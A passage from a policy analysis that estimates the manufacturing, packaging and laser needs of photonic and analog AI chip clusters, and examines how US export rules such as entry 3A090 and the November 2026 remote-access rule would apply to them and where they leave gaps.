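TrendForce judges that Chinese companies still trail in high-end photonic chips and in combining optics with electronics. It reports that the Chinese company CanSemi has completed a 12-inch photonics line for 90 to 65 nm processes and plans to move towards 45 nm, but it gives no capacity for the line. But MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips* notes that China has plenty of the older machinery that photonic chips require, and strong fibre-optic and laser industries.

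In June 2025, a photonics hub of Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced that it had completed a production line for lithium niobate photonic chips. MERICS puts the line's capacity at 12,000 six-inch wafers a year. It is a research line and could not make Lightmatter's silicon chips, but its output is useful for comparing area. A six-inch wafer has a quarter of the area of a 300 mm one, so the line produces about 212 m² of wafers a year. The small cluster's 16 m² of photonic silicon equals about four weeks of that output, and the large cluster's 21,000 m² equals about a century of it. If only whole dies are counted, about 32 of which fit on a six-inch wafer, the figures rise to six weeks and nearly 160 years.

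### Packaging, lasers and testing

Finished wafers need several more steps before they become working processors. For TSMC's photonic chips, TrendForce lists bonding them to electronic chips, testing the pair, packaging them, attaching optical fibres and checking the complete system. Any of these steps could hold up production for longer than making the wafers does.

If each of the six chips in a Lightmatter package had a 98% chance of being installed correctly, and one failure ruined the package, 89% of the packages would work. At 95% per chip, 74% would. These losses are worse than ordinary yield losses because each failed package wastes up to five good chips.

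The large cluster would need 15 million such packages, compared with a million for the H100s. AI processors already strain the supply of advanced packaging, which Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, describes as scarce. Zeng gives TSMC's target for CoWoS, its method of mounting several chips on a shared silicon base, as 125,000 wafers a month. If each Lightmatter package needed a base as large as its four photonic dies, about 32 bases would fit on a wafer. The cluster would then need 470,000 base wafers, or nearly four months of production at TSMC's target rate. TPUs would need more packages, about 22 million, but each holds one ordinary die, and many more companies can package those.

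Lasers have to be made from another material, usually indium phosphide, because silicon does not emit light efficiently. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues report up to 40 milliwatts from lasers bonded to silicon and up to 250 milliwatts from lasers on pure indium phosphide chips. Supplying 1.6 watts to each Lightmatter processor would take 40 of the weaker lasers or 7 of the stronger ones. The small cluster would therefore need 80,000 to 460,000 lasers, and the large one 106 to 600 million.

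At 0.1 mm² each, 600 million lasers would cover only 60 m², or a few thousand six-inch wafers. Mounting and aligning them would take more work than making them. Existing suppliers also have little spare capacity. Live in the Future reports that the laser maker Lumentum has allocated all the output of its Japanese factory and cannot meet demand for some of its products.

Testing takes time because each core's optical parts need measuring and calibrating as well as its electronics. If this takes ten minutes per photonic die, the small cluster's 45,800 dies would take ten testers about a month, and the large cluster's 60 million would take 1,150 testers a year, running day and night. The optical industry is preparing to handle similar numbers, as estimates cited by TrendForce imply that TSMC would make 78 million photonic dies a year at 10,000 wafers a month. Those dies are for communications,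 however, and because 648 fit on a wafer, each has less than a third of the area of a Lightmatter core.

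## What the estimates mean for chip controls

Supporters of photonic and analog computing in China argue that these chips let the country's existing factories produce more computing power, so it can build useful AI hardware without the chips and machines that the United States withholds. They do not usually claim that the chips are dense.

### The case for a way around the controls

*Controlling Light*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Lightelligence's chief executive, Yichen Shen, said at a conference in 2020 that photonic chips depend little on the manufacturing process. He said electronics made at 28 nm could therefore match the effect of electronics made at 7 nm. In 2023, Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed Chinese think tank, called photonics a chance to "change lanes and overtake". Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University,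 reportedly predicted that photonic chips would eventually make electronic ones obsolete.

In June 2026, Lightelligence and Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened a photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai. Jiang's *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* quotes the laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, on the advantages of optical computing in bandwidth, latency and energy efficiency. Zou did not mention throughput per chip or per wafer. The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab* (2026) reports that Zou also described the lack of mature software that can use photonic hardware efficiently as an obstacle.

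Lightelligence says it is the first company to deploy hybrid optical-electronic computing on a large scale. Digital multipliers provide half the peak speed of its PACE 2 card, so the number of installed chips would be a poor measure of optical computing without the share of the work that light performs.

The Chinese company Anatrix makes a similar case for analog electronics. *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Anatrix's AX100 chip suits mature processes and solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds. Solving a matrix equation means working backward from the result of a multiplication to its input. With the matrix from the first example, (2, 1) and (3, 4), the chip would receive the result (16, 39) and find the input (5, 6). The circuit represents the equation, and its voltages settle at the solution.

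How fast 100 nanoseconds is depends on the size of the equation, which Global Times does not give. A digital chip needs about *n*³/3 MACs to solve for *n* unknowns, so the AX100's speed would be equivalent to 0.03 TOPS with 16 unknowns and 112 TOPS with 256. In tests with two AI models, the method cut the computation needed to update the models' parameters by 92% and 56%. These savings do not carry over to a whole training run, because most training of large models avoids solving such equations due to the computation required.

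MERICS, a German institute that researches China, expects China to take a leading role in photonic chips. It argues that China's large AI and quantum industries can provide customers, while Western companies such as Intel have struggled to find buyers for their innovations. This industry forecast is reasonable, but it does not address how much computing a wafer of these chips would provide.

CSIS is more cautious. In an essay whose latest examples are from 2023, it judges that photonics is more likely to link electronic chips than to replace them any time soon. Events since then support this view. Lightmatter now concentrates on optical links, Huawei uses them in its clusters, and optical links account for most of the demand for new photonic wafers. CSIS also warns the United States against assuming that Chinese chipmaking has a permanent ceiling, and says controls may push China to invest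 more in alternatives.

Chip measurements do not support Shen's comparison as a claim about throughput. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 reaches 0.76 TOPS/mm² at 8 bits. The 28 nm MEGATRON chip reaches less than a third of that density, with less precise weights. Lightmatter's processor would reach about a sixtieth of the A100's density if its control chips were made at 28 nm. Shen's claim is better supported for latency on a few small problems.

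Supporters also point out that photonic chips do not need extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced chip-printing technology, which China cannot buy. The same is true of 28 nm digital chips, including Google's first TPU, which is denser than any photonic processor measured so far.

### One task, one cluster, one frontier site

A few chips are enough for a single specialised task, so silicon area, power and wafers are not obstacles. CSIS describes one example, ACCEL, which combines optics with analog electronics and was made by SMIC on a 180 nm process. Its developers at Tsinghua University reported 3,000 times the speed of a leading GPU on certain computer-vision tasks. The obstacle is usability, because the problem has to fit the hardware and data has to reach the chip fast enough. If a computer takes two microseconds to deliver an equation, solving it in 100 nanoseconds instead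 of 500 shortens the total time by only 16%.

A cluster of 12 million TPP would also be physically possible. With Lightmatter's processors, it would need about 280 photonic wafers and a megawatt of power, which a state or a large company could easily obtain. The obstacle is again using the cluster, because the operator would have to run a large model across more than 11,000 processors, and nobody has shown that with even a hundred. Analog memory chips would need fewer wafers and far less power, but they would be poorly suited to training.

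Such a cluster would matter if it worked as well as GPUs. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so a model with 37 billion active weights, like DeepSeek-R1, would need about 7.3 trillion trillion operations to learn from 33 trillion tokens. At 16 bits and 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would finish in about nine months, which is slow by current standards but still useful.

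A builder with only old factories would still have little reason to choose photonics, since 28 nm TPUs would reach the same TPP with a third as many wafers. China also may not always need a substitute. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to review licences to export some chips to China case by case. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. If BIS grants these licences freely, demand for workarounds will fall.

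At the scale of a frontier installation, the main obstacles for photonics are wafers and packaging, since the optical dies alone would take two years of TSMC's estimated capacity. Power use is a disadvantage but would not rule out such an installation. The silicon would cover about three football pitches, which is small for a site of this kind, so low density matters because of the cost of making and connecting the chips.

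Analog memory would use little power and its wafers would be affordable, but usability would remain an obstacle because nobody has shown that a model with a trillion weights tolerates analog errors. A frontier installation is more plausible for running trained models than for training them.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent restricted GPUs in another country without a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that its export rules did not cover computing power provided over a network.

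The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows the gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

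A data centre that already provided such services has 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal.

Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share resources and balance workloads as a unit, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between buildings. It covers chips listed in entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them. A data centre filled with chips outside that entry would therefore seem to need no licence under this rule, even if their combined TPP were far above 12 million.

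### How a photonic or analog chip would count

Entry 3A090 uses two measures, TPP and performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the thresholds:

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
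| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip below 4,800 TPP is exempt if it is not designed or marketed for data centres. The January 2026 rule refers to the same technical note for its definition of TPP. Neither the summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's overview lists a change to these thresholds.

BIS added performance density in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), to stop buyers from assembling many smaller chips into an equally powerful machine. The formula is

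performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

with the area in square millimetres. The H100's value is 19.4. At 8 bits, the threshold of 5.92 corresponds to 0.74 TOPS/mm².

The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon as fins instead of lying flat. Foundries generally switched to these at 16 or 14 nm. The applicable area is therefore zero for a 28 nm chip with planar transistors and for a photonic die without logic, and dividing by it gives no usable density. The most natural reading is that the density tests do not apply to an all-planar chip, which leaves only the limit of 4,800 TPP.

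The next table applies the thresholds to the chips from the cluster estimate. The regulation uses theoretical peak speed, so the Hermes figure here is for its fast mode.

| Chip | Transistors | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | non-planar | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Groq | non-planar | 6,560 | 9.0 | 3A090.a |
| ADEPT (simulated) | planar, on most 22 nm processes | 2,624 | no area counts | below the limit |
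| Lightmatter | non-planar control chips | 1,048 | about 0.5 | below the limits |
| TPU | planar | 736 | no area counts | below the limit |
| Hermes | non-planar | 505 | 3.5 | below the limits |
| MEGATRON | planar | 21 | no area counts | below the limit |

None of the photonic or analog chips would qualify under 3A090. ADEPT would fall under 3A090.b if its electronics were non-planar, because its density would then be about 4. A larger Hermes could also qualify, since a version that filled an 858 mm² die would have about 3,000 TPP at the same density of 3.5.

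The remote-access rule has the same gap. About 11,450 Lightmatter processors would reach 12 million TPP without including any chip that 3A090 covers. BIS could close the gap by counting all AI processors toward the total, but that would bring in large numbers of ordinary chips. At present the gap is mostly theoretical, because nobody could run a large model well on such a machine.

The wording of entry 3A090 is also open to dispute. It covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", and its list of examples includes in-memory processors and accelerators but does not mention optical ones. Hermes, MEGATRON and the control chips in Lightmatter's package all contain digital processing circuits, but an exporter could argue that the multiplications happen outside those circuits and should not count towards TPP. The entry would be even harder to apply to a purely optical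 die sold without its electronics.

Bit length is ambiguous too. The TPP calculation uses the longer of the input and weight bit lengths, which is easy to determine for a digital design. In an analog chip, noise may reduce the real precision of both. For Lightmatter's processor, using 16 bits instead of 8 doubles the TPP.

Nominal bits are easier to enforce than effective bits, which depend on how a laboratory defines and measures error. But nominal bits count noise as precision. Bit slicing would not create a loophole, because multiplying two 10-bit numbers as 5-bit slices takes four products. A chip's TPP at 10 bits is therefore half its TPP at 5 bits, and the regulation uses the higher value.

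### What outsiders could see

A low-density cluster is not necessarily conspicuous. Matching the small cluster would take 179 racks of Lightmatter's processors, compared with two racks for 86 Rubins. But from outside, the photonic cluster would look like any other small data centre, and it would draw less power than two of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, of which Huawei has deployed more than 1,000.

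A frontier installation would be much harder to hide. A photonic version would draw 1.2 gigawatts, about as much as the computing equipment in Colossus 2, and would need substations and cooling plants that show up in satellite images. But observers who assumed that the site held H100s would overestimate its computing capacity, putting it at 1.7 million H100s instead of the equivalent of one million.

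Analog memory, by contrast, would lead an observer who estimated capacity from power to underestimate it. Enough MEGATRON arrays to match a million H100s would draw only about 0.14 gigawatts, excluding memory and networking, even if full operation quadrupled the arrays' power. The observer would count about 200,000 H100s. More silicon does not necessarily produce more heat, so low density makes a site easier to notice only if its energy efficiency is also poor.

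The supply chain offers better evidence for photonics. Few factories make photonic wafers in volume, so an order for hundreds of thousands of wafers and hundreds of millions of lasers would displace other customers. But the 280 wafers needed for a small cluster could easily pass as an order for optical links.

Ordinary mature chips are much harder to track. Under the 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that a logic chip is restricted if it uses a 16/14 nm or finer process or non-planar transistors, but not otherwise. The foundry can overcome the presumption with an approved designer's datasheet, for example, or in some cases by confirming that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Lightmatter's package has 50 billion, so its 12 nm control chips would attract scrutiny despite the processor's low TPP. The same circuits at 28 nm would not trigger the presumption. The November rule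 reduces the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence, but its changes concern advanced-node chips.

Controls on factory equipment have a similar blind spot. The Federal Register (2025) lists lithography machines with wavelengths of 193 nm or longer only if they can resolve 45 nm or less and align successive layers to within 2.4 nm. It calculates resolution as

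resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. A 193 nm machine that prints through air has an aperture of up to about 0.93, which gives 52 nm, so it is not on the list. An immersion machine prints through water and reaches 1.35, or 36 nm, so its alignment accuracy decides whether it is.

Photonic dies made at 90 nm need only lithography machines that are not on the export control lists. Logic at 28 nm normally needs immersion lithography for its finest layers, but China already has many 28 nm production lines. Neither export records nor equipment controls would reveal a Chinese factory that switched a few wafer lots from car chips to AI chips.

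### Signs that would change the assessment

The most useful signs are measurements of complete chips and working systems. The thresholds below are judgements about where the balance between old and new factories would start to shift.

| Measurement | Best so far | Level that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit density of a complete chip at 28 nm or older, with every die counted | 0.28 TOPS/mm² (digital TPU), 0.23 (MEGATRON, 4-bit weights) | 1 TOPS/mm² |
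| Input rate of a photonic core of 64 by 64 or larger, with all channels running | 1 GHz | 5 GHz |
| Language model run on photonic hardware | about half a billion weights | 100 billion weights, as accurate as an 8-bit digital version |
| Share of peak speed on such a model | not yet demonstrated | 30%, the low end for GPUs |
| Chinese capacity for 300 mm photonic wafers | one line completed, capacity unpublished | 10,000 wafers a month |

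At 1 TOPS/mm², a frontier installation would need about 2.4 times as much silicon as one built with H100s. With the largest printable dies, it would need about 39,000 wafers before losses, or less than two and a half days of SMIC's capacity. Each chip would have about 6,900 TPP, so 3A090 would cover it even if it used planar transistors. The export limit would therefore restrict foreign trade in such chips, but would do little about those made and used in China.

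Photonic capacity would matter more if the chips ran at a faster clock. At today's density, a line making 10,000 wafers a month would need three years to make the optics for the large cluster. If the same cores ran at 5 GHz, it would need less than four months. Much of that capacity might still go to optical links, so outsiders would also need evidence of who ordered the wafers and what designs are on them.

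Purchases are another useful sign. The Next Web mentions a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres that run largely on domestic chips by 2028. A large order for photonic or analog processors under that plan, together with published results on a current language model, would be much stronger evidence than a new laboratory or a record set by an optical core measured without its converters.
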